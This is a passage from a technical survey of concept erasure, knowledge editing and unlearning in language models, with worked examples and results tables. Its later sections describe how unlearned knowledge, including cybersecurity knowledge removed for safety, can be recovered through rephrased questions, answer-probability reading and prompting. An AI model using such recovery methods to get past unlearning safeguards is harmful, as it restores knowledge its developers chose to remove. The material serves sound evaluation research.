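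EMBER is easier to limit to one word, since one would subtract the Apple feature only from the row for "MacBook". With the output matrix unchanged, "Apple" could still lead to "MacBook". The same edit is less suitable for "Harry" because it changes the vector for both the prince and the wizard. With either word, later layers may rebuild the association.

CRISP and ELM can target a specific association through the choice of training texts. For CRISP, the target texts would be sentences in which "MacBook" evokes Apple, and the texts to preserve would include ones about iPhones, MacBook keyboards and other laptops. The model could then learn to reduce an Apple feature after "MacBook" but not after "iPhone". The two sets could also separate Harry the wizard from Harry the prince, if the words before "Harry" show which one is meant.

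For ELM, one can replace the expert introduction with the original sentence and the novice introduction with the same sentence about a laptop:

$$p_{\text{target}}(x \mid c, \text{MacBook}) \;\propto\; p(x \mid c, \text{MacBook})\left(\frac{p(x \mid c, \text{laptop})}{p(x \mid c, \text{MacBook})}\right)^{\eta}$$

With $\eta = 1$, the right-hand side is $p(x \mid c, \text{laptop})$, the base rate. This would remove everything distinctive about a MacBook, so it is better to apply the ratio only to "Apple" and the words tied to it, and rescale the probabilities to add up to one. None of the papers on these methods tests such a change, and CRISP's results after relearning suggest that a link removed by training could return easily.

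## Damage to other senses, other facts and general ability

Every method described so far changes more than its target. The damage may affect only one word in one kind of sentence, or it may leave the model unable to write a sentence. Because the causes differ, a test for one kind of damage can miss the others.

### Other senses of the edited word

EMBER changes a word's embedding wherever the word appears, so Suslik and colleagues tested edited words in sentences unrelated to the erased subject. For each edited token, one language model wrote a prompt using the word in a neutral context. Another compared the replies before and after erasure and labelled the new reply as consistent, incoherent, or a "semantic shift", meaning coherent but with different facts or a different topic.

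After SNMF and EMBER erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model still described the scent of a rose normally. When asked to define romance, it described a style of music, whereas the original model had described an emotion. When asked for a romantic film to watch that night, it started a list and then got stuck repeating itself. In the same test, Gemma correctly described Prince Harry after Harry Potter was erased.

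The damage depended on how exclusive a word was to the erased subject. Suslik and colleagues measured this with TF-IDF, a score that is high for words that are common in texts about a subject and rare elsewhere. The words that led to incoherent replies mostly had much higher scores than the words that led to consistent ones. "Hogwarts" means almost nothing outside Harry Potter, so little is left after an edit removes that meaning, whereas "Harry" has many other uses. Methods that don't change the embeddings showed the same pattern, so editing embeddings can't be the only cause. EMBER also changed few words, 31 to 86 tokens per subject in Gemma and 22 to 174 in Llama.

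By this measure, "MacBook" is more at risk than "Harry", because it seldom appears in texts unrelated to Apple. Removing one link should damage the word less than erasing a whole subject, but these experiments didn't test that. The Prince Harry result is also a fairly easy case, since the title identifies him, and a prompt without it, such as "Harry married Meghan in", would be a harder test.

### Other facts about the same subject

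An edit can preserve a word's meaning and still corrupt other facts about the thing the word names. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Also Knows*, used ROME to change Lionel Messi's native language to Chinese in GPT-2 XL. The edit also changed the model's output for Messi's club from FC Barcelona to Shanghai Shenhua.

To measure such errors, they added prompts to CounterFact that mention the edited subject but test an unrelated relation. They counted how often the model's original answer was still more likely than the newly inserted one. The unedited model scores 100 percent because the answers are its own top predictions. The table gives the percentages for 10,000 separate edits to GPT-2 XL.

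| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Other subjects, same relation | Same subject, other relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 21.0 | 24.1 | 78.6 | 100.0 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.2 | 47.8 | 70.6 | 74.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 76.0 | 41.1 |
| RETS | 100.0 | 71.5 | 68.6 | 78.5 |
| RETS, other subjects not protected | 100.0 | 67.2 | 35.1 | 86.9 |

The usual test of specificity, which covers other subjects, shows almost no damage from ROME. But on 59 percent of the questions about other facts, the inserted answer became at least as likely as the original. ROME scored 48.5 percent on the same measure in GPT-J and 53.6 percent in Llama 2 7B. In a separate test of 1,000 edits to GPT-2 XL, MEMIT scored 61.3 percent and RETS, proposed by Liu and colleagues, scored 79.3 percent.

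The cause is the position of the edit. ROME and MEMIT edit at the subject's last token, before the model has processed the relation. RETS instead edits at the relation's last token, such as "of" in "is a native speaker of". It edits layer 36 of 48, where the hidden state contains information about both the subject and the relation. To protect other subjects, RETS adds keys from 20,000 other prompts to the matrix $C$ in ROME's formula, much like adding extra copies of the prince's key to protect "Prince Harry".

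RETS loses some accuracy on paraphrases and on other subjects. At the word "of", the average cosine similarity between keys was 0.54 for prompts about different subjects with the same relation, and 0.39 for paraphrases of the edited prompt. An edit at this position therefore affects other subjects more easily than it affects paraphrases. RETS also made the model's writing less fluent. It is poorly suited to loose associations, since a prompt like "She opened her MacBook and" has no relation at which to make the edit.

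Later work suggests that this problem is hard to solve by protecting more examples. *Disentangling Knowledge Representations for Large Language Model Editing* (2025) found that AlphaEdit's restriction on updates was too coarse to protect other facts about the edited subject, and that adding examples of facts to protect was not always enough. The paper's method separates the part of the subject's representation related to the target fact from the rest, then edits only that part. A longer list of kept prompts about the MacBook is therefore worth having, but it may not be enough if the edit acts on the whole representation.

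Mentioning the edited subject can also cause errors about other things. In one case, a mention of the Louvre made an edited model say that Obama was born in Rome. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) found that a single edit can cause severe damage when the edited subject appears in the context, and linked this to excessive attention to the subject. Removing "Apple", "macOS" and "Siri" from "MacBook" would take several edits to one subject, and *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports that most studies overlook how such edits might disturb one another.

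### Facts that should have changed too

Some errors occur because an edit leaves related facts unchanged. If an edit gives Messi a new team, his league and country of residence may also need to change. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes the *ripple effect* of an edit and proposes six criteria for evaluating them. It illustrates the criteria by giving the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe. The last column of the table adapts each criterion to removing Apple from "MacBook".

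| Criterion | After the edit to Prince | After removing Apple from "MacBook" |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Prince is also Nicholas's brother | "Apple sells a laptop called the" would change |
| Compositionality I | The professions of Prince's siblings include Nicholas's | "The maker of the MacBook is based in" no longer favours Cupertino |
| Compositionality II | The founder of Paisley Park Records has a brother called Nicholas | "The laptop sold in Air and Pro versions is made by" no longer favours Apple |
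| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the same brother | "Mac laptop" no longer evokes Apple |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still his sister | No equivalent, since a MacBook has one maker |
| Relation specificity | His mother is the same | The MacBook's weight and price are the same |

One can't simply copy these criteria. In the first row, logic requires the reverse fact to change, but when removing an association it should usually stay. The two compositional criteria are also optional, since meeting them in full would amount to deep unlearning. Aliases and other relations matter in almost every case.

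Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of 5,000 edits and tested three editing methods on five models. The methods were good at changing the edited fact but did badly on most of the benchmark's criteria. Larger models handled ripple effects better, and edits to frequently mentioned entities led to more logical errors. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing any weights, gave the best results but still left a lot of room for improvement. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that models do worst on the two-step questions and that performance falls further as the number of steps grows. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that locate-and-edit methods still give unsatisfactory results on complex tasks, despite several attempts to improve them.

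Edits seem to spread between facts that are similar inside the model more than between facts that are logically connected. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) traces unwanted changes mainly to correlations among a model's internal vectors. *ChainEdit* (2025) describes findings that facts with similar embeddings are more prone to unwanted changes, and that wanted changes depend on how similar two facts' training gradients are. An edit to "MacBook" could therefore weaken the link between "iPad" and Apple, which should stay, and fail to change how the model completes "The maker of the MacBook is based in".

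According to *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), an edited model often still contains the original fact but doesn't output it because it attends too strongly to the edit. This mechanism would explain both why consequences of the old fact survive and why the edit damages unrelated facts.

### When two concepts share a direction

Overlapping directions set a mathematical limit on how precisely any linear edit can work. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, derive it for two directions of length 1, $u$ to keep and $v$ to remove, with cosine $\rho$ between them. A matrix $P$ that does the job perfectly must satisfy

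$$Pu = u, \qquad Pv = 0$$

Split $u$ into a part along $v$ and a part perpendicular to it, where $s$ also has length 1:

$$u = \rho v + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\; s$$

Applying $P$ to both sides removes the first term and gives

$$u = \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;Ps, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lVert Ps \rVert = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

The matrix must therefore stretch $s$ by this factor. The factor is 1.25 at a cosine of 0.6 and 3.2 at 0.95, and no such matrix exists at a cosine of 1. The matrix also stretches anything else the model represents along $s$, including noise, by the same factor.

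SPLINCE, the version of LEACE that protects a chosen task, imposes exactly these two conditions. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the cosine between the concept and the task was 0.89, which gives a minimum stretch of 2.24. The SPLINCE matrix in that example stretches one direction by this minimum, so no other matrix that meets both conditions could stretch less.

Accepting an imperfect edit reduces the stretch. If $P$ may change $u$ by up to $\delta$, leave up to $\varepsilon$ of $v$, and stretch no direction by more than $K$, then

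$$\delta + |\rho|\,\varepsilon \ge 1 - K\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

If the cosine between $u$ and $v$ is 0.95, a matrix that removes $v$ completely and lengthens no vector must change $u$ by at least 69 percent of its length. These limits apply to a single matrix used on every input. An edit that acts only at "MacBook" can avoid harming "iPhone", but the limits still apply to the meanings of "MacBook".

### Erasing a feature or silencing its output

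Samanta and colleagues built small autoencoders to see how this limit affects a trained network. Each compresses 16 features into a hidden state $h$ of four numbers, then reconstructs the features as $\mathrm{ReLU}(Uh + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature is present in about a tenth of the inputs. Two features, A and B, point in exactly opposite directions, so removing the axis for B also removes A.

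The table compares ways of removing B in 30 such models. AUROC here measures how well B's output detects B, and 0.5 is again the score for guessing.

| Intervention | AUROC for B | Squared error for A |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| LEACE | 0.502 | 0.0440 |
| Train B's output towards zero, hidden state fixed | 0.504 | 0.0203 |

LEACE more than doubled the error for A. Its guarantee allows this because it doesn't protect any particular feature. Training B's output towards zero did no harm to A but left the information about B in the hidden state.

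Much of that information was easy to recover. In a larger set of 100 models, Samanta and colleagues restored a single number, B's bias, to its value before suppression, and AUROC rose from 0.505 to 0.815. At a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms, the output detected B in 35.5 percent of the inputs that contained it. Training had mostly pushed B's score below zero, where ReLU sets it to zero, but B still raised that score in every model. Recovery was partial because B's score also varies with other features that share the hidden state.

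A larger output is not enough to show recovery. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value also increased B's output, but the output was larger for inputs containing only A than for those containing only B. AUROC fell to 0.159, far worse than guessing. It would be a similar mistake to conclude that a language model has recovered the MacBook link because "Apple" has become more likely, without checking whether it has become more likely after "laptop".

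Restoring the bias worked less well in other designs. In a network with an extra trainable layer, restoring it raised AUROC only from 0.509 to 0.538, while AUROC before suppression was 0.787. With GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, suppression made the output about twenty times smaller but left AUROC at 0.851. The output could still identify B without any repair, so a low probability alone doesn't show that an association has been removed.

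The recovery also failed when the encoder, which produces the hidden state, could change during suppression. The length of B's vector fell from 0.2000 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias then gave an AUROC of only 0.501. Samanta and colleagues continued training the models with a silenced B in three ways. Training only the other 15 outputs shrank B's vector to 0.0025. The same training with B set to zero in every input left it at 0.2000, and training only B's output left it at 0.1756. So most of the weakening came from training the other outputs while B was present in the inputs.

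In these data B is independent of the other features, so for their outputs it is only noise. If $v$ is now the vector by which B enters the hidden state, the error on the other outputs is

$$L(v) = L(0) + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{n}\,v^\top H v$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of B, $n$ is the number of features, and $H$ measures how strongly the other outputs respond to each direction. Training them therefore shrinks $v$ in every direction they respond to. The proof holds the rest of the network fixed, which the actual training did not.

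Even then, some information about B remained. A linear probe scored 0.508 after training on the other outputs, but a more flexible classifier based on decision trees scored 0.718. Adding a little noise to the hidden states reduced the decision-tree classifier's score to 0.506.

Training on text worth keeping may preserve the association that an edit is meant to remove, because the association can help the model predict that text. If the unwanted association is between "MacBook" and "Apple", for example, "Apple" helps to predict the operating system that MacBooks run and the shops that sell them.

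These experiments don't establish that language models contain concepts that share an axis, though they may well. When Samanta and colleagues let 1,200 autoencoders learn their own directions, A and B were nearly opposite in 5 percent of runs where the two features appeared independently and in 48 percent of runs where they never appeared together. The second condition also made each feature slightly rarer, which may account for some of the difference. Harry the wizard and Harry the prince seldom appear in the same text, so they could plausibly share an axis.

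### The related term in other sentences

An edit can also make the related term less likely where it belongs. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, tested for this damage directly. Their method, OVE, stops a model from reproducing a memorised passage by lowering the score of chosen words in it. It finds MLP neurons that contribute to such a word and changes the vector $v_j$ that each neuron writes:

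$$\Delta v_j = \delta_j\,(UU^\top)^{-1}u_r$$

Here the columns of $U$ are the output vectors of every word in the vocabulary, $u_r$ is the output vector of the unwanted word, and $\delta_j$ is the requested change in the neuron's score for that word. This is the least-squares solution for changing that score and no other. It can't be exact, because 4,096 numbers aren't enough to set about 50,000 scores separately.

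The new vector also applies in every other sentence where the neuron is active. OVE targets a score of −20 times the original, but achieves only a fraction $c$ of this change, where $c$ depends on the word. A contribution that favoured the word is therefore multiplied by $1 - 21c$. If $c$ is 0.2, the factor is −3.2, so the neuron suppresses the word more than three times as strongly as it originally promoted it.

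To measure the damage, Hakimi and colleagues collected other sentences in which the unwanted word was the correct next word and the unedited model predicted it. They call these *same-target controls*. They edited OLMo-7B separately for each of 634 memorised passages. The table compares their edits, under two limits on the number of vector changes per passage, with REVS, an earlier method that makes about 376 changes per passage. A passage counts as recoverable if the model came close to reproducing it in any of 21 attempts, which used several ways of generating text.

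| Method | Passages still recoverable (%) | Same-target predictions broken (%) |
|---|---|---|
| OVE, up to 5 changes | 24.5 | 19.3 |
| OVE, up to 20 changes | 2.1 | 53.3 |
| REVS | 32.0 | 4.1 |

For "MacBook", the same-target predictions are tested with sentences such as "The iPhone is a product of", where "Apple" should remain the top prediction. With up to 20 changes, OVE broke more than half of the same-target predictions, but average accuracy on three general tests of reasoning and knowledge fell by less than 0.6 points.

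The words that were easiest to suppress also tended to cause the most damage. Choosing the position where OVE could make the most efficient change broke 10.7 percent of the same-target predictions. Choosing the rarest word instead broke 0.9 percent but left far more passages recoverable.

Which method does less damage depends on the model. In Llama 2 7B, OVE with up to 5 changes broke 4.3 percent of the same-target predictions and REVS broke 12.4 percent. REVS also more than doubled the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text. Its settings were for a larger vocabulary than Llama 2's, and adjusting them reduced the damage but didn't eliminate it.

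### General ability and repeated edits

Removing a whole subject can affect general ability, even if it is the only removal. Suslik and colleagues measured this with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many fields. Llama's accuracy fell from 65.0 percent to 63.6 after EMBER, 62.2 after RMU, 59.3 after CRISP and 58.7 after SNMF. Ratings of how fluently the models wrote and how well they followed instructions barely changed. Some edited words could still send a model into a loop, but most test prompts don't contain those words. Removing a single association should do less damage than removing a subject, but a good average score is still little evidence that the model handles the sentences most at risk.

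The harm can grow suddenly when edits accumulate. Hakimi and colleagues applied edits for 100 passages to OLMo-7B one after another, in three different orders. The table shows how much the edits raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from its starting value of 16.59.

| Method | After 10 edits | After 50 | After 100 | Range at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVE, up to 5 changes each | +0.27 | +1.30 | +52.88 | +1.51 to +107.65 |
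| OVE, up to 20 changes each | +0.88 | +3.21 | +255.17 | +8.14 to +747.42 |
| REVS | +0.01 | +0.98 | +2.10 | +1.24 to +2.60 |

All three orders used the same 100 passages, so the order alone determined whether the first version of OVE did slight or severe damage. REVS was much more stable but left 26 percent of the passages recoverable, compared with 3.7 percent and 0.3 percent for the two versions of OVE. With the lower limit, OVE made far fewer changes than REVS but changed the weights about four times as much overall.

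ROME sometimes failed more abruptly. Certain single edits, known as *disabling edits*, left a model repeating one word and unable to do other tasks. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced them to a mismatch between the published formula and the code. The formula uses the averaged key $k_*$ throughout, but the code replaced it in two places with $k_o$, the key of the bare prompt:

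$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_o}$$

If the two keys barely overlap, the denominator is close to zero and the update becomes very large. In the earlier example with $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$, the correct denominator is 1.25. If $k_o$ is $(1, -0.2)$, the denominator in the code is 0.05, which makes the update 25 times larger for the same required change.

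Using $k_*$ everywhere solved the problem. After 5,000 successive edits with the repaired code, GPT-J gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 97.9 percent of cases, compared with 62.4 percent with the original code. Slower damage still occurred, and the score for similar subjects that should not change was 59.5 percent after those edits, compared with 80.6 percent when each edit started from a fresh model.

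*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) found that repairing ROME with consistent keys kept the model stable but often left the edit ineffective for the facts that used to cause a collapse. For those facts, the key of the bare prompt is very different from the average key used in the edit. Adding one of ROME's random openings to the test prompt raised success to 100 percent, but the edit worked on only 17 percent of paraphrases in GPT-2 XL and 33 percent in GPT-J. A test of a ROME edit to "Harry" or "MacBook" therefore needs both prompts that begin with the word and prompts where other text comes first.

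## Testing whether the association is gone or hidden

An edited model that no longer completes "The MacBook is a product of" with "Apple" may have lost the association, or may still hold it without expressing it. In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, restoring a single bias brought back much of a silenced feature. Four kinds of test help tell these cases apart, from weakest to strongest: the original prompts, paraphrases and other question formats, probes on hidden states, and relearning.

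### Changing the question

If the model no longer favours "Apple" on the original prompts, the edit works on the sentences used to compute it. If the same is true of paraphrases held back from the fitting, the effect doesn't depend on one wording. Neither result shows that the information is gone, because the model might only have learned to avoid the answer on prompts similar to those used for the edit.

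Microsoft Research's *Forgotten, or just hidden?* (2026) summarises a study in which high forgetting scores went with high recovery of the supposedly forgotten information. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. They then used six methods to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of these authors. Four methods changed the model's weights: NPO, the simpler SimNPO, RMU, and AltPO, which also rewards plausible alternative answers. The other two left the weights unchanged; one added examples to the prompt and the other added trained vectors.

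The main score, forget quality, compares the model's behaviour on the forgotten questions with that of a model that never trained on those authors. The best possible score is 1. When the model had to forget 20 authors, NPO, SimNPO and AltPO all scored above 0.94, and RMU scored 0.58. The two prompt-based methods scored 0.006 or less.

Gupta and colleagues tested recovery only for the four methods that changed the model, using 40 questions about just two authors. A second language model rewrote each question in eight styles and revised the attempts that failed. A third model rated how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and any rating above 0.2 out of 1 counted as a recovery.

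| Method | Forget quality, two authors | Recovered, all styles (%) | Recovered, multiple choice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0 |

Before unlearning, the model's average was 87.5 percent, so even the best method lowered recovery by less than 15 points. These percentages probably include some guesses. When a person checked ten replies, the automatic decision was wrong for three: it counted two false answers as recoveries and missed one true one. The study compares the edited models with the model before unlearning. It has no comparison with a model that never learned about these authors, so it is hard to say how much of the 73 to 84 percent is surviving knowledge.

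Multiple-choice questions recovered the least knowledge here, but in the tests of PISCES and MEMIT they revealed knowledge that open questions missed, so no single format is always the most revealing. The questions that leaked also differed between methods, and the correlation between two methods' leakage scores was never above 0.29.

Translating the questions into seven languages, without rewriting them further, recovered only 33 answers in 1,116 attempts. This test measured word overlap with a reference answer, so the result isn't comparable with the others. Translation recovered none in Arabic, Hindi or Japanese, possibly because an answer in another script shares few words with an English reference.

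### Reading the probability of each answer

A model can also fail a multiple-choice test while still giving the right answer the highest probability. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of these models scored close to the 25 percent expected from guessing when choosing A, B, C or D. Shone and Dunlap then removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the answers. In 14 of 23 models, the correct answer still ranked first for most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning.

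An earlier study, *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), found less of this. For most unlearned models, the answer format was not masking retained knowledge, but RMU's results differed markedly between formats. The two studies covered different sets of models, which may explain why their findings differ.

For the MacBook, this test compares the probabilities of "Apple", "Dell", "HP" and other makers on the target prompts, even if the model replies "I don't know". If "Apple" still leads by more than it does when "laptop" replaces "MacBook", the edit has only hidden the association. If it doesn't, the preference for "Apple" is gone in those sentences, but the model's hidden states may still contain the association.

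### Why a linear probe can miss the concept

LEACE removes everything a linear probe can use, in the sense of linear guardedness, but a nonlinear probe may still detect the concept. Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state at "Harry" is −3 or 3 when the name means the wizard and −1 or 1 when it means someone else, with both signs equally likely in each case. Both classes have a mean of 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove. But the square of the coordinate is 9 for the wizard and 1 for the others, so a probe that can compute squares separates them perfectly.

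Even a very small neural network can do this. Two ReLU neurons are enough to remove the sign:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|$$

The result is 3 for the wizard and 1 for everyone else. A language model's own MLP layers can do the same calculation, so the model could still predict "Potter" after an erasure that makes every linear probe fail.

To remove this kind of signal, an eraser has to match more than the class means. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, introduced LEOPARD, which learns a projection that makes the whole distributions of the classes as similar as possible. It measures the difference between two classes with the maximum mean discrepancy:

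$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')] + E[k(y,y')] - 2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are random hidden states from one class, $y$ and $y'$ are from the other, and $k$ measures how close two states are. If $k(x,y) = xy$, the formula compares only the means, and it gives zero for the two kinds of Harry. LEOPARD uses $k(x,y) = e^{-(x-y)^2/2\sigma^2}$, for which the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. With $\sigma = 1$, the result for the Harry example is 0.93.

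Saillenfest and Lemberger tested nonlinear probes on three datasets: 176,000 tweets labelled as African-American English or Standard American English, the biographies used to test LEACE, and GloVe word vectors grouped by gender bias. The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent. The LEOPARD column shows results after running LEACE and then LEOPARD.

| Data and concept | No edit | LEACE | LEACE, then LEOPARD | Guessing |
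|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets, dialect | 88.0 | 84.5 | 57.2 | 50.0 |
| Biographies, gender | 99.4 | 98.6 | 55.9 | 53.5 |
| Word vectors, male or female bias | 100.0 | 96.3 | 51.8 | 50.0 |

LEACE barely affected these probes. The result for word vectors agrees with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that gender was easy to recover after projection.

Running LEACE before LEOPARD matters because LEOPARD alone does not always match the class means closely enough. When 150 of the word vectors' 300 dimensions were kept, probe accuracy was 70.3 percent with LEOPARD alone and 55.9 percent with LEACE run first.

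### What nonlinear erasure costs

Stronger erasure also removes more of the other information. On the biographies, a classifier predicted a person's profession with 80.0 percent accuracy before any edit and 79.8 percent after LEACE. Accuracy was 65.5 percent after the version of LEOPARD in the table, which kept 150 of 768 dimensions. Keeping 250 dimensions raised it to 70.1 percent, but also raised accuracy in predicting gender to 59.7 percent. On the tweets, two earlier nonlinear methods removed dialect and preserved sentiment better than LEOPARD did.

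*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2025) is about this trade-off. Obliviator trains an encoder in several rounds to reduce any statistical dependence between the hidden states and the concept, while preserving other information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compares Obliviator with its own method on the same kind of biographies. When gender accuracy fell to about 56 percent, close to guessing, profession accuracy with Obliviator was also about 56 percent. A version that used profession labels during training reached about 61 percent.

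Some loss is unavoidable because gender and profession are correlated in the data. But the method from Simai and colleagues kept about 74 percent at similar gender accuracy, so most of Obliviator's loss was avoidable. Their method trains an encoder to turn each hidden state $x$ into a vector $z$, and a decoder to rebuild $x$ from $z$ and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, $z$ doesn't need to contain it. A second term in the training objective penalises any remaining dependence between $z$ and the label.

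Simai and colleagues proved that if the reconstruction is perfect and $z$ is fully independent of the label, no probe can recover the concept from $z$, and $z$ keeps all the other information. Training doesn't guarantee either condition, and the proof also assumes that the concept is independent of everything else worth keeping. That assumption fails for "Harry" if the wizard mostly appears in fiction and the prince in news reports.

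A vector is also of little use for editing if the language model can't continue from it, even when no probe can recover the association. Obliviator may return vectors with a different number of coordinates from the original hidden states, and those can't go straight back into the model. Simai and colleagues' method can produce vectors in the original format by decoding $z$ with a chosen label, such as "not the wizard".

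### MANCE

MANCE (Manifold Aware Concept Erasure) keeps each hidden state in its original format and tries to limit the damage by restricting where the state can move. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the assumption that hidden states from natural text lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space, called a manifold. Moving a state along this surface should preserve more of its other information than moving it off the surface. Each round has four steps:

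1. Use a small neural network that predicts the concept to find the direction $u$, of length 1, in which its prediction changes fastest at the hidden state $x$. Train a new network from scratch every eight rounds, because removing the most obvious signal can expose others.
2. Find the unedited hidden states nearest to $x$, and compute the main directions $v_1, \dots, v_r$ in which these neighbours vary. The number $\sigma_\ell$ measures how much they vary along $v_\ell$.
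3. Keep only the part of $u$ that lies along those directions, and give more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary more:

$$d = \sum_{\ell=1}^{r} \sigma_\ell\,(v_\ell \cdot u)\,v_\ell$$

4. Scale $d$ to length 1, call the result $\hat d$, and move $x$ along it:

$$x' = x - \lambda\,(x \cdot \hat d)\,\hat d, \qquad \lambda = \min\!\left(\lambda_{\max},\; \frac{\varepsilon R}{|x \cdot \hat d|}\right)$$

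Here $R$ is the average distance from $x$ to its neighbours, so no step is longer than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of that distance.

For example, suppose the hidden states have two coordinates, and the neighbours vary by 3 along the first and 0.5 along the second. If the classifier's direction is $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $d = (1.8, 0.4)$ and $\hat d$ is about $(0.98, 0.22)$. The classifier responds more to the second coordinate, but MANCE moves the state mostly along the first, where natural hidden states vary more. With $x = (2, 1)$, $R = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the new state is about $(1.90, 0.98)$.

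MANCE can run alone or after another eraser. MANCE⁺ runs LEACE first. MANCE⁺⁺ does this too, and also removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. In the Harry example, this extra step would remove the coordinate that differs only in spread.

Avitan and colleagues tested the methods in 119 settings. Of these, 39 paired 13 language models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters with three concepts: sycophancy, gender and safety. The other 80 used image vectors of faces, with 40 attributes to erase and two choices of attributes to preserve.

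They measured leakage as the accuracy of a new nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They also limited how much accuracy could fall on a control task, such as predicting profession when erasing gender. The table gives the average leakage on the text settings, in percentage points, when control accuracy could fall by at most one point. Each average covers 36 to 38 of the 39 settings, because the others exceeded that limit.

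| Eraser | Alone | Followed by MANCE |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 19.1 | 1.5 |
| INLP | 15.2 | 1.8 |
| IGBP, an earlier nonlinear method | 11.5 | 1.6 |

MANCE⁺⁺ averaged 1.7 points of leakage at this limit, but it stayed within the limit in only 33 settings. When control accuracy could fall by three points, its leakage averaged 0.1 points across 37 settings. Results varied widely between concepts. Linear methods were enough for sycophancy. For gender, MANCE⁺⁺ brought probes to within half a point of guessing in 3 of 13 models at the one-point limit and in 12 at the five-point limit, while Obliviator did so in none.

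On images, MANCE⁺⁺ had the clearest advantage when the attributes to preserve were closely correlated with the one to erase. It stayed within the one-point limit for 19 of 40 attributes and within the three-point limit for 34, compared with 2 and 15 for Obliviator. Obliviator's results on text are inconsistent. Its leakage is zero in a comparison that includes only 13 settings within the one-point limit, but 4.3 points in another that includes all 39.

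The evidence for the manifold idea is less direct than the evidence for the method. Avitan and colleagues also tested a version that could move hidden states in any direction. It left between 5.7 and 10 points of leakage and broke the limits more often. It also multiplied every step by the same number and had no cap on distance, so either change could explain its poor results.

Applying MANCE to a language model would also be slow. A full run took about eight minutes, compared with a few seconds for LEACE, and each new hidden state needs its own search for neighbours in every round. The edit can't be merged into the model's weights. The experiments measured what probes could recover from the hidden states, but didn't test what text a model would generate after the edit.

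### Probes need fresh data

A report published under the name d_model describes how language model agents found erasers that work better than LEACE against nonlinear probes. Searching for erasers this way makes careful testing more important, because an eraser can succeed on the data used to choose it and fail on other text.

This problem, overfitting, also affects LEACE, as Razdan and Balamurugan's probe scores on new examples showed.

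A reliable test needs three separate sets of sentences: one to compute the eraser, one to train the probe, and one to score the probe. LEACE leaves nothing for a linear probe to learn in the sentences used to compute the eraser. A probe trained on those sentences would therefore miss any signal that remains in others, even if it were scored on new data.

The tests of MANCE don't fully meet this standard. Avitan and colleagues split the 12,000 examples in each text setting into 7,200 for training, 2,400 for deciding when to stop training the probes, and 2,400 for scoring, which suggests that the probes trained on the same examples as the eraser. They also scored every round on the final 2,400 and reported the one with the lowest leakage within the limit. With that many examples, chance can shift a probe's accuracy by about one point, so choosing the best of many rounds makes the leakage look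 smaller than it is. This selection affects all the iterative methods in the comparison, but not LEACE, which has only one result. The bias is too small to explain a drop from 19.1 points to 1.5, but it makes the difference between 1.5 and zero hard to interpret.

A probe for a single word needs examples from many makers, as the eraser does. It should be trained on products other than the MacBook, so that it can't succeed just by recognising the word. If it then predicts "Apple" more often for "MacBook" than for an ordinary laptop, the hidden state still contains the link in a form shared with other products. For "Harry", the labels can be the wizard and other people, but all passages from the same book or news article should go in only one of the three sets.

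If a range of probes fails on fresh data, that is good evidence that the link is hard to read at that layer and position, but the link may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger (2024) give RMU as an example in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* Probes do poorly on the hidden states of a model treated with RMU, yet cleverly written prompts can still make the model reveal the information.

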